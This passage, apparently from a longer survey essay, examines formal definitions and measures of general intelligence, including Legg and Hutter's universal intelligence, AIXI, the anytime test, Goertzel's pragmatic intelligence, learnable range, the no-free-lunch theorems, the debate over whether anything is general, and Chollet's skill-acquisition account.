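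They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>. The *universal intelligence* of an agent is then

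*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>, summed over all computable environments *μ*

Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment with very elaborate behaviour that pays the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

To see how the weights work, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10. One agent earns the full reward in the simplest environment and none in the others. A second agent earns half the reward in the simplest environment and all of it in the other two.

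| Complexity | Weight | Narrow agent's reward | Broad agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 0 | 1 |
| Universal intelligence | | 0.25 | about 0.157 |

The narrower agent wins. To draw level, the broad agent would need 87% of the reward in the simplest environment.

The full sum has many more environments at each level of complexity, but all the weights together add up to no more than 1. So for any margin of error, some finite list of environments is enough to determine an agent's score to within that margin. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) give a rough example in which about 16 environments, with complexities of 4 or less, have around 95% of the weight. They point out that a genius who is bad at simple things would get a low score.

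Legg and Hutter use the same weights to explain why Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low universal intelligence. Chess is fairly complex, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in other environments. A crude learning program scores higher by keeping a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, then taking that action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. A program that also remembers the previous step does better still, because it can learn to alternate between two actions when the environment rewards that. These rankings seem sensible, but Deep Blue scores badly partly because its speciality is complex. A program that specialised in a few very simple games could be just as narrow and score much higher.

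### How learning affects the score

The agent isn't told which environment it is in, so it has to find out while rewards are already available. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1/2 for the right action in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. An agent that gets it right from the start receives a total of 1. An agent that needs one round to work out the right action receives 1/2, and one that needs five rounds receives 1/32. If the environment instead gives 1/1000 in each of a thousand rounds, an agent that misses the first five loses only half a percent of the total.

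How much slow learning lowers an agent's score therefore depends on when environments give reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that delaying most of the reward generally takes a longer program, so the environments with the most weight tend to give reward early. This favours agents that learn quickly or start with the right habits.

The same calculation applies to the two machines in the workshop. Suppose every job pays evenly over a year. The learner loses a week of pay in each job and earns about 98% of the total. The fixed machine earns full pay in its thousand jobs and nothing in the others. The learner scores higher if jobs outside the thousand have more than about 2% of the weight. If every job pays over only two weeks, the learner scores higher only if those other jobs have more than half the weight.

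Legg and Hutter say that their measure tests how quickly an agent learns from data, and that a fast learner could be called "data efficient". So Goldfeder and colleagues are only partly right to classify the definition as one about doing. But the measure does not separately penalize the experience an agent had before the test or the computation it uses. Three agents that behave identically during the test get the same score, even if one has practised simple games for centuries, another has answers that a programmer wrote in, and the third works everything out in the first round. Chollet's measure, by contrast, takes account of priors and experience.

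### AIXI, the ideal agent

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible universal intelligence. He and Legg derived their measure from it. AIXI starts by treating each environment's weight as the probability that it is in that environment. After every observation and reward, it raises the probability of environments in which they were likely and lowers that of the rest. It then calculates the expected future reward of every possible plan across all the environments and takes the first action of the best one.

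With the three environments above, AIXI would initially assign a probability of about 89% to the simplest, 11% to the second, and 0.3% to the most complex. If it then observed something impossible in the simplest environment but equally likely in the other two, the probability of the second would rise to about 97%.

AIXI maximises the measure because both weight environments by the same initial probabilities. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent has maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence if and only if it acts optimally given those probabilities, and calls the result unsurprising because the measure is defined using the same weighted average that an optimal agent maximises.

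Nobody can build AIXI, because *K* is uncomputable and there are far too many possible futures to check. Hutter also defined a limited version, AIXI<sup>tl</sup>, which searches only programs up to a chosen length *l* and running time *t*. This version is computable but far too slow to use, since even a length limit of 100 bits would require it to consider around 10<sup>30</sup> programs for every action.

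Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very high on their scale compared with some machine learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. A scale that might rank people below a simple learning program is far from the ordinary idea of general intelligence. Departing from it this far would be useful only if we could learn something important from the scores that we couldn't learn from ordinary judgments.

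### Uncomputable scores

No program can calculate *K* for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest that works, we would have to rule out every shorter program, but there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually produce the right output. So we cannot calculate an agent's exact universal intelligence either.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run many statistical tests. If we *defined* randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all, and we would have to call it random. An examiner could similarly estimate universal intelligence by generating environments at random and testing the agent in each. This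 is a good defence of the definition, but an estimate is useful only if we have some idea of its error. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness work on such a test and describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that successive estimates can approach the true value without ever reaching it for certain.

Goldfeder's group calls the definition "not feasible" because no system with finite resources can be strong in such a vast set of environments. But the definition measures intelligence by degree, so it can be informative even if no system gets close to the maximum score. A system can also score high without being strong everywhere, because complex environments have so little weight.

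Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that computable agents can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards, so only a limited number of early steps matter much. An agent could store AIXI's actions for those steps in a table and do anything afterwards. With ten possible observations at each step, a table for a hundred steps would need about 10<sup>100</sup> entries, so this is not a practical way to build an agent. Such an agent is essentially Block's conversation machine again. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent succeeds by a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it would solve a huge range of problems.

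### The choice of reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine. A pattern that takes a short program in one programming language may take a longer one in another. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes *K* by at most a constant number of bits, *c*. The weights can therefore change by a factor of up to 2<sup>c</sup>. Legg and Hutter concede that this can change how agents rank, but they expect little effect on highly intelligent agents if we choose among simple reference machines.

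Even small changes in complexity can reverse the agents' ranking, though. Suppose a second machine assigns the three environments complexities of 5, 2 and 10, instead of 2, 5 and 10. No complexity changes by more than three bits, but the narrow agent's score falls from 0.25 to about 0.03, and the broad agent's rises from 0.157 to about 0.27.

Leike and Hutter prove that the problem can be far worse. For any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, they construct an environment that acts normally while the agent sticks to that behavior but gives no reward after the first deviation. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment a very large weight. If AIXI uses that machine's weights, it will stick to the behavior unless doing so has almost no prospect of reward. Since it never deviates, it never discovers that deviating would not have ended its rewards. If the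 chosen behavior is bad enough, this AIXI scores almost as low as possible under the original weights. They can also change the weights used in the measure, instead of the agent's, so that doing nothing gets very nearly the highest possible score.

A simpler construction shows that the measure may reflect very little breadth. In one environment, an agent's first action determines whether it receives full reward forever or none. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, and its performance in all the other environments hardly affects its score.

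The choice of machine matters much less when the task is only to predict a sequence. A predictor sees the next item whatever it guessed, so bad initial weights cause only a limited number of mistakes. In an agent, bad initial weights can rule out an action, and the agent then never observes the result that might have corrected them.

One response is to allow only "natural" reference machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, so they have not shown that sensible choices give absurd results. But nobody has a satisfactory account of which choices are sensible. One proposal was to average over machines based on how easily they imitate one another, but no stable average exists. Another is to require a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative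 theory" of intelligence. This fits Majumdar's view that a claim about generality has to specify a distribution of tasks. Choosing a reference machine does specify one, but it is hard to tell from the machine which tasks the examiner has favoured.

Some critics reject the weights no matter which machine is used to define them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the effort to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. An examiner who shares that view would still need another way to weight an infinite list of environments.

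### Free computation

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that two agents that behave identically get the same score under this measure, even if one needs infinitely more computation to choose its actions. Legg and Hutter deliberately left resources out of the measure. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it *more* intelligent just for having a smaller brain. They think efficiency is important but separate from intelligence.

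The rat example is persuasive about brain size, but less so about time. The measure counts turns rather than seconds, so an agent that thinks for a century before each chess move is not penalized, though in most real environments it would have missed its chance to act. Legg and Hutter could reply that a suitable environment would include a clock, but the formal agent always gets its turn, however long it takes.

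*Measuring Intelligence through Games* suggests replacing the weights with the Speed Prior, which favours environments that are quick to compute over those with the shortest descriptions. This helps an examiner who has to run the environments, but the score still doesn't penalise the agent for the computation it uses.

### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe tried to turn the definition into a test for any animal, person or machine. They wanted an examiner to be able to stop the test at any time and still get a score, which would be more accurate the longer the test ran. This required several changes to the formula.

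They first replace the infinite sum with a sample *S* of *m* environments and limit the agent to *n* interactions in each. An agent's score is its average reward over the sample:

*Υ*′(*π*) = (1/*m*) Σ *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>(*n*), summed over the environments *μ* in *S*

Here *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>(*n*) is the total reward from the first *n* interactions. Simplicity no longer appears as a weight in the sum, but it affects which environments the examiner draws.

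They also replace *K* with a measure that includes running time. For each program that produces an environment, they add the program's length to the logarithm of its longest response time. The environment's complexity is the smallest of these totals. A 20-bit program that takes up to 1,024 steps to respond would count as 30 bits, using base-2 logarithms. This measure is computable if the number of interactions is limited, and it makes very slow environments unlikely to appear in the test.

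Another change removes environments in which every agent would score the same, such as one that always gives the same reward. At every point, an agent must have at least two courses of action that would lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. Many familiar games fail this requirement. In draughts, for example, a player can reach a position that is lost whatever they do. The examiner can fix this by giving more points for losing later.

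Sampling by simplicity would still produce mostly easy environments, so the final version adapts to the examinee. This gives complex environments more weight than they have in Legg and Hutter's sum, and the examiner need not spend much time on environments that are far too easy or too hard. If the three environments in the earlier example counted equally, the narrow agent would average 0.33 and the broad one 0.83. An adaptive test would not weight them exactly equally, but an agent that did well in the simplest environment could not rely on being given more like it.

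In practice the test had limited success. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) discusses results from a prototype and concludes that it "does not measure intelligence properly". The paper still defends the idea of a universal test, in which everyone gets exactly the same task and only the interface changes to suit the examinee. In September 2026 the AGI Society included the anytime test in its list of proposals for measuring general intelligence, but noted that no empirical test is generally accepted. The poor results weaken the hope that a good formal definition will lead fairly directly to a good test, but they do not refute Legg and Hutter's definition, because the prototype could have failed for reasons unrelated to the definition.

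### Goertzel's practical version

Goertzel proposed two other changes in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). He wanted a definition closer to the intelligence of people and practical AI systems, which combine some universality with some specialisation. He first lets the examiner choose weights that reflect the environments and goals of interest, and calls the result *pragmatic general intelligence*. He then divides by the resources the agent uses, which gives *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) sets out the full formula:

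*Π*<sub>Eff</sub>(*π*) = Σ *ν*(*μ*) *γ*(*g*, *μ*) *τ*<sub>g,μ</sub>(|*T*|) [*η*<sub>μ,g,T</sub>(*Q*) / *Q*] *V*<sub>μ,g,T</sub><sup>π</sup>

The sum runs over environments *μ*, goals *g*, time periods *T* and amounts of resources *Q*. *ν* is the weight of each environment, and *γ* is the weight of each goal in that environment. *τ* is 1 if the length of the period suits the goal and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a minute is too short to judge a farmer's harvest. *η* is the probability that the agent uses *Q* units of resources, where *Q* combines time, memory and energy into one number. *V* is the expected reward, as before.

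Examiners who can choose the weights freely can test a household robot mainly on household environments, and people would probably do much better with weights based on human life than with Legg and Hutter's. But a score is weak evidence of generality unless the weights cover a broad range of environments, since Deep Blue would do extremely well if an examiner put all the weight on chess.

Dividing reward by resources can also rank an agent that almost completely fails a task above one that succeeds. An agent that earns the full reward using one unit of resources scores 1, while an agent that earns 5% of the reward using a hundredth of a unit scores 5. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* mentions the alternative of treating reward and resource use as separate objectives and looking at the trade-offs between them, which avoids this problem. Neither approach penalizes an agent for the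 amount of data it learns from, except through the reward it loses while learning.

Goertzel also defines *intellectual breadth* separately from the overall score. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of an agent's weighted, resource-adjusted success that comes from situation *i*, its breadth is the entropy of those shares:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>

Entropy is zero when all the success comes from one situation and rises as success spreads more evenly over more situations. In the original three-environment example, if both agents use the same resources, the narrow agent has a breadth of 0 bits and the broad agent about 0.77. Breadth therefore reverses their ranking on universal intelligence without changing the weights. But entropy depends only on how success is divided among environments, so an agent that earns 1% of the reward in every environment is as broad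 as one that earns all of it.

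## Breadth as the range of domains a system can learn

Some people define general intelligence by *learnable range*, the range of domains a system can learn. Bees build combs, but no bee has ever learned to build a dam as beavers do. A person can watch both animals and then design a dam with a honeycomb frame inside, although natural selection never prepared people to build either combs or dams. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises readers to judge a system's generality by how much it learns instead of how much it knows.

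To make this exact, we can adapt the formula for performance breadth by giving the weights to domains instead of tasks. Let *s*<sub>d</sub>(*n*) be the highest skill the system reaches in domain *d* within *n* units of experience, starting from the same state each time. With weights *w*<sub>d</sub> and a pass level *θ*, its learnable range is

*L*(*θ*, *n*) = Σ *w*<sub>d</sub>, summed over the domains with *s*<sub>d</sub>(*n*) ≥ *θ*

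If one task stands for each domain, this is performance breadth at *n* = 0. In the workshop example, the learner's range rises from 0 to 1 when *n* reaches a week, and the fixed machine's range never changes.

In the formula, the system starts each domain afresh because learning one thing can use up the time or memory needed for another. Someone might be able to become a surgeon or a concert pianist, but not both. MIRI describes a test with this problem, based on a proposal by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, in which a machine would have to pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs. MIRI doubts that any single person could pass them all, but thinks many unusually able people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each. Such people have a small performance breadth on the list but a very large learnable range. MIRI also describes a test suggested by Goertzel that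 fits learnable range better, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as other students do, and earns a degree.

### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had worked on a definition of this kind in 2008. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he explained how to quantify an agent's success at steering events towards what it prefers. If *N* outcomes are possible and *m* of them are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved, its optimization power in bits is

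log<sub>2</sub>(*N* / *m*)

An agent that achieves one of the best four outcomes out of 4,096 has exerted 10 bits.

In his next post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he argued that intelligence should be measured as optimization power divided by the resources the agent needed, or by the optimization that went into making the agent. By the second measure, a bee shows little intelligence in building its comb, because natural selection did most of the optimization. The "cross-domain" requirement excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess. MIRI later used the post's title as its definition of general intelligence.

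Dividing by resources causes the same problem here as in Goertzel's formula, since an agent that achieves almost nothing can get a high score by using almost no resources. But natural selection is a good reason to account for resources somehow. It produced the bee, the beaver and the human brain, so given enough time its range is wider than any animal's. This took billions of years of variation and selection in living populations, and an engineer can sometimes find in an afternoon what selection would take ages to reach. If *n* is unlimited, natural selection is one of the most general processes we know of. Few people would call it highly intelligent, so a definition based on learnable range probably needs a limit on experience.

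### Humans, chimpanzees and shared cognitive work

Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains about three times as large. Humans can learn metallurgy, navigation, contract law and calculus, while chimpanzees learn none of these. Our distant ancestors never worked in these domains, so selection cannot have given us a separate instinct for each. On their site, Yudkowsky and Soares use diving as an example. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. Humans have no instinct for either, but have traveled faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in metal vehicles they designed.

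If one species is better than another at learning many different things, the simplest explanation is that those things require much of the same cognitive work. Forging a blade and steering a ship look very different, but both require a person to correct movements as errors appear and break a long job into stages. A brain that got better at this work would get better at both trades, and at trades not yet invented. This argument compares species, so it doesn't depend on whether abilities correlate among people.

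Society explains only part of the difference between what humans and chimpanzees can do. No human could build a rocket alone. People inherit the knowledge of thousands of generations, and chimpanzees have no schools. But chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned to read books or do algebra, while children who grow up in literate homes learn to read.

Intuition is a poor guide to how much two domains have in common. Driving a red car takes the same abilities as driving a blue one, and playing noughts and crosses takes almost nothing that a lawyer needs. Chess turned out to be closer to noughts and crosses than many experts had expected. MIRI quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of an ultra-intelligent machine. Deep Blue then beat the world champion with methods that were little use outside chess.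 By contrast, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a variant of the first algorithm to master Go also broke records in chess and excelled at Atari video games. So a domain can have a lot in common with others and still be mastered by specialised methods.

The range of domains a system can learn is also separate from human-level ability. Humans are born with specialized adaptations for running, throwing and outwitting one another, in addition to whatever lets them learn so widely. A machine without those adaptations might be worse than a person at most everyday activities but still learn far more domains than a chimpanzee. Another machine might learn domains that no person could. On this definition, AGI is therefore distinct from "human-level AI", whereas a battery like Hendrycks's equates the two by scoring systems against an educated adult.

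### Learning in other animals

If generality comes in degrees, other animals should have some of it. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) and found that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence. Much of the evidence comes from correlations between cognitive tasks, with animals that do well on one tending to do well on others. The reviewers warned that researchers still need to validate the common factor behind these correlations before treating it as general intelligence, particularly in primates. This seems right, because the factor could reflect something like boldness around unfamiliar equipment, and correlations among mice don't measure how many domains a mouse can learn.

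The review also distinguishes abilities that develop automatically, with fixed content, from abilities that an animal learns until they work just as smoothly. The two may look the same in an adult. To tell them apart, a researcher has to watch how the animal acquires the ability, or raise the animal somewhere that requires a different skill.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Some researchers think that a general learner is impossible in principle, and they usually cite a family of results called the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms have the same average performance over all possible problems. In their setting a problem is a function *f* that gives a score to each of a finite number of options. The algorithm tries an option, sees its score, and chooses another option that it hasn't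 tried. Performance can be any measure based on the scores found so far, but computing time doesn't count. For any algorithms *a* and *b*, and any number of tries *m*,

Σ<sub>f</sub> 𝔼[performance of *a* on *f* after *m* tries] = Σ<sub>f</sub> 𝔼[performance of *b* on *f* after *m* tries]

One odd consequence is that, when the goal is to find the highest point of a landscape, an algorithm that always heads downhill does as well on average as one that heads uphill.

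*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) lists all 16 functions that assign one of two scores to each of four options. The options can be pictured as four boxes arranged in a square, each of which either holds a prize or is empty. Whatever order a searcher opens the boxes in, it finds its first prize in the first box in 8 of the 16 arrangements, in the second box in 4, in the third in 2, and in the fourth in 1. The remaining arrangement has no prizes. No strategy can improve on this, because the contents of the open boxes carry no information about the closed ones.

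Similarly, any system that learns from examples labelled "yes" or "no" gets 50% of unseen examples right on average across all possible ways of labelling them.

The theorem also holds for some smaller sets of problems. Igel and Toussaint explain that it holds for a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling the options of any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set. Suppose the four boxes always hold exactly two prizes. The six possible arrangements form a set that is closed under permutation, so any strategy takes 5/3 openings on average to find a prize. Now suppose the two prizes are always side by side, never diagonal. If the first box is empty, the box diagonally opposite must hold a prize, so a searcher should open it next. The table compares this strategy with one that opens a neighbouring box after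 an empty one.

| Arrangement of prizes | Average openings, opposite box next | Average openings, neighbouring box next |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side (4 arrangements) | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Diagonal (2 arrangements) | 2 | 1.5 |
| All six | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Each strategy has an advantage on one group and loses exactly as much on the other.

Sets that are closed under permutation are rare. Four boxes have 65,535 possible nonempty sets of arrangements, and only 31 are closed. The proportion falls extremely fast as the number of options grows. Igel and Toussaint also show that ordinary kinds of structure, such as a rule that the best and worst scores are never next to each other, break the condition.

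It would be easy to conclude that the theorems don't matter in practice, but Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls this a mistake. Showing that real problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't show which algorithm suits them. If the prizes in the boxes are usually diagonal, a searcher who assumes they are side by side will do worse than someone who opens boxes at random. If *P*(*f*) is the probability of meeting problem *f*, then

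expected performance = Σ<sub>f</sub> *P*(*f*) 𝔼[performance on *f*]

so an algorithm does well only to the extent that it is aligned with *P*.

Wolpert applies this even to the usual practice of testing several learning methods on data held back from training and keeping the best. A scientist who kept the worst method would do equally well on average over all possible problems. No scientist does this, so scientists must share some assumption about *P*, although Wolpert notes that it is very hard to write down.

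### Problems with structure

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence about what *P* is like in practice. Random data almost never compress, since the chance that a random string can be shortened by *k* bits or more is at most 2<sup>1−*k*</sup>, or about one in 524,000 for 20 bits. Real datasets and their labels compress a great deal. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of photographs and of various tables of data, and in most cases the result was far smaller than a plain list of the labels.

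If many domains have simple rules, a learner that prefers simple rules can do well in all of them. One way to make this precise is a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

true error ≤ training error + √[(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*]

*K* is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the rule the learner found, and *n* is the number of examples. If the rule takes 1,000 bits and there are 100,000 examples, we can be 99% confident that the true error is no more than about 6 percentage points above the training error. The formula is the same in every domain, but it is useful only in domains where some short rule fits the examples well.

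To test how widely one bias can apply, the researchers arranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks as if the numbers were pixels, then trained computer vision networks on them. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned from them, and bounds of this type accounted for most of their performance. Language models also favoured simple number sequences, even before training. So engineers who meant to build in knowledge about images or text also built in a preference for simplicity that helps in many other domains.

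Wolpert responded to earlier work along these lines by arguing that a preference for short programs is just another assumption about *P*. Goldblum and colleagues can accept this, since they argue from datasets and do not claim that simple rules must work in every possible world. A better objection is that people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so existing datasets are a biased sample of problems. This bias matters little for a definition of general intelligence, though, because people are not interested in whether a machine can learn a domain that consists of noise.

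### The argument that nothing is general

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorems in a broader argument that no system is general, including the human mind. It runs roughly as follows:

- No algorithm works best on every problem, and a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none to spend on each.
- A system that performs well must therefore fit some limited class of problems.
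- Evolution fitted the human mind to the problems of survival in the physical world.
- A mind that fits only a limited class of problems is not general.

Their evidence about humans starts with Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is hard for computers and chess is easy, while the reverse is true for people. They infer that walking is a harder problem than chess but feels easy to people because human survival depended on it. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, loses to computer programs that are not particularly difficult to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. Some animals can also do things that humans cannot do well, such as echolocation.

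The example of Carlsen is better evidence that humans lack depth than that they lack range. Humans did not evolve to play chess, yet millions have learned it. Chess is outside every human's learnable range if the pass level *θ* is the strength of the best programs, but within most adults' range if *θ* is the ability to play a sound game, and Carlsen's results give no basis for choosing between these levels.

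The point about energy counts against a system that has to prepare for every task in advance, but a learner can wait until a pipe leaks before using energy to learn plumbing. The theorems don't favour specialists either, because a specialist does exactly as well as any other system over all possible problems. A system can also be general without being the best at anything, like an athlete who comes second in every event.

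Goldfeder's group has more convincing reasons to think that breadth has drawbacks. Training one model on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks compete for its capacity. Some large models send each query to a specialised part of the network, which suggests that specialisation is useful even inside a system that looks general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its developers concentrated on that one problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's site illustrates the trade-off with an everyday example. Alice has just moved to a new town and memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth will do better everywhere else.

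However, a system may lose little by being able to learn many domains. Goldblum's group notes that separate hand-designed methods for analysing text and images gave way to neural networks each suited to one kind of data, and then to a single design, the transformer, that can handle both. An engineer may still train a separate transformer for each job, but this is not evidence against a wide learnable range, because that range depends on what one learner could learn to do.

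The last premise is the most doubtful, because it treats generality as all or nothing. No mind can solve every problem, and a simple example shows this without a no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose someone picks a long random string, scrambles it with a secure cryptographic function, and publishes the result. A trivial program that stores the original string can output it, but no learner of realistic size could work it out. This limit doesn't shrink the difference between a human's range and a chimpanzee's, just as steel is still more rigid than rubber even though no material is perfectly rigid.

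### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun made the same argument more bluntly on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" because the phrase refers to human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. He also said that we "suck" at chess because our brains lack the speed and memory to search through enough possible moves.

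Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but held that the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He described both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, meaning that they can in principle carry out any computation. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

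Taken literally, the claim about learning anything computable is false of every computer program. If a program always gives a prediction for the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, someone can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite digit. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong, no matter how much time, memory and data it has. Because the sequence depends on the learner's own code, this failure is little evidence about whether the program could learn plumbing. A more practical objection is that being able to carry out any computation is different from being able to learn. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it can't learn without a learning program.

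Goldfeder's group replied that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which it doubts, people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny part of the space of possible problems. It argued that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Arithmetic supports the group's claim about limited capacity. If a question depends on 100 yes-or-no facts, there are 2 to the power 2<sup>100</sup> possible rules for answering it. A mind with 10<sup>18</sup> bits of memory could represent at most 2 to the power 10<sup>18</sup> of them, a negligible share. But for nearly all the rules it misses, the shortest description is about as long as a table with 2<sup>100</sup> entries. Nobody could write such a rule down, and it is hard to see why anyone would want a machine to learn it.

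Both sides accept that finite systems specialise and that people can learn a great deal that evolution didn't prepare them for. They disagree mainly about whether a system with a wide but limited range should be called "general". Ordinary usage supports Hassabis, since a hospital can be called general even though it provides only medical care. But his appeal to unlimited time and memory is unnecessary, and it would make natural selection count as general too.

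### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI), a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything humans do and can also learn other useful tasks. They measure progress towards it by how fast a system acquires new skills. In terms of the formula above, they want a learnable range of 1 at a superhuman pass level, over human tasks and other useful ones, with the smallest possible *n*. They don't expect one system to have all these skills at once, and think one AI should work on protein structures and another should do the laundry.

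We can judge SAI by the group's own criteria of feasibility, consistency and assessability. SAI is more feasible than a system that can already do everything, because it can put off learning a task until someone needs it. As worded, though, it is impossible, because it must exceed people even at games like noughts and crosses, which many people already play perfectly. Requiring SAI only to match people in such cases would solve this.

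The group rejects Chollet's description of human intelligence as general "in a limited sense," calling it a contradiction in terms. But no system can adapt to everything, and the group itself limits SAI to tasks that humans can do or that have some use. It's hard to see why a system can be adaptable within limits but not general within limits.

The group thinks that speed of adaptation gives SAI a clear metric, but an examiner would have to make several more decisions before measuring it. Suppose one system learns nine trades in a week each and never learns the tenth, while another learns all ten in three weeks each. The first system's median time is one week and its mean time is infinite, while the second's median and mean are both three weeks. If the examiner averages speeds instead, the first system learns 0.9 trades a week and the second about 0.33. The first system wins on median time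 and average speed but loses on mean time, because the three measures treat the trade it never learned differently.

Whether a system has become a faster learner also depends on the unit used to measure learning. Doubling the number of computers may halve the time a system takes to learn a trade, even though it still needs just as much practice. An examiner would then record an improvement only if they counted hours rather than examples.

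The group restricts SAI to tasks that have "utility" but does not define the word. It mentions economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions, and suggests that the choice makes little difference to its argument. The definition matters a lot for measurement, however, because a system may adapt quickly to profitable tasks and slowly to others. An examiner who wants to measure SAI therefore needs a list of tasks, weights and a pass level, just like an examiner who measures performance breadth.

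An advantage of testing speed of adaptation is that the examiner can invent new tasks, so a developer can't prepare the system for each one. But even on a new task, some systems start with more relevant knowledge than others. A qualified electrician will learn to install solar panels faster than a school leaver, and we can't tell from their times alone which of them is the better learner.

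## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

To compare the electrician with the school leaver fairly, an examiner would have to allow for what each already knew. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes this allowance by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience, and how far the tasks go beyond what it has practised. Under this definition, the electrician's quick progress counts for less because she started with much of the knowledge the job needs.

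### Why skill is weak evidence of intelligence

The argument starts from the claim that a developer can give a program skill at any task known in advance, either by building in knowledge or by supplying data. In the 1960s, a researcher named Evans used the first method. He worked out how to solve the geometric puzzles found in intelligence tests and wrote the method into a program, ANALOGY, that solved them. To illustrate the second, Chollet imagines a table that stores a good action for a huge number of situations in a video game. When a new situation comes up, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. The table barely generalizes, but it could master any game for which the developer can generate unlimited practice.

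OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, came fairly close to this in practice. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, though only in a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Once the public could play against it, people well below champion level took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

If developers can give a program skill, then its skill alone doesn't show how it was acquired. A person's skill usually does. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other subjects. Deep Blue acquired its strength differently, so we can't draw the same conclusion about it. Chollet thinks this explains why critics seem to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. On his view, the intelligence behind a chess program was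 in the engineers, who could have applied the same thinking to many other problems. The program records the result of their thinking and is not itself intelligent.

He concludes that we should measure the rate at which a system turns priors and experience into skill at tasks that neither it nor its developer knew about beforehand.

The premises strongly support a slightly weaker conclusion, that skill at tasks announced in advance is poor evidence of an ability to learn. They don't show that "intelligence" has to mean learning. Chollet accepts that other definitions may be valid, and says task performance is the right measure when the only goal is to do that task well.

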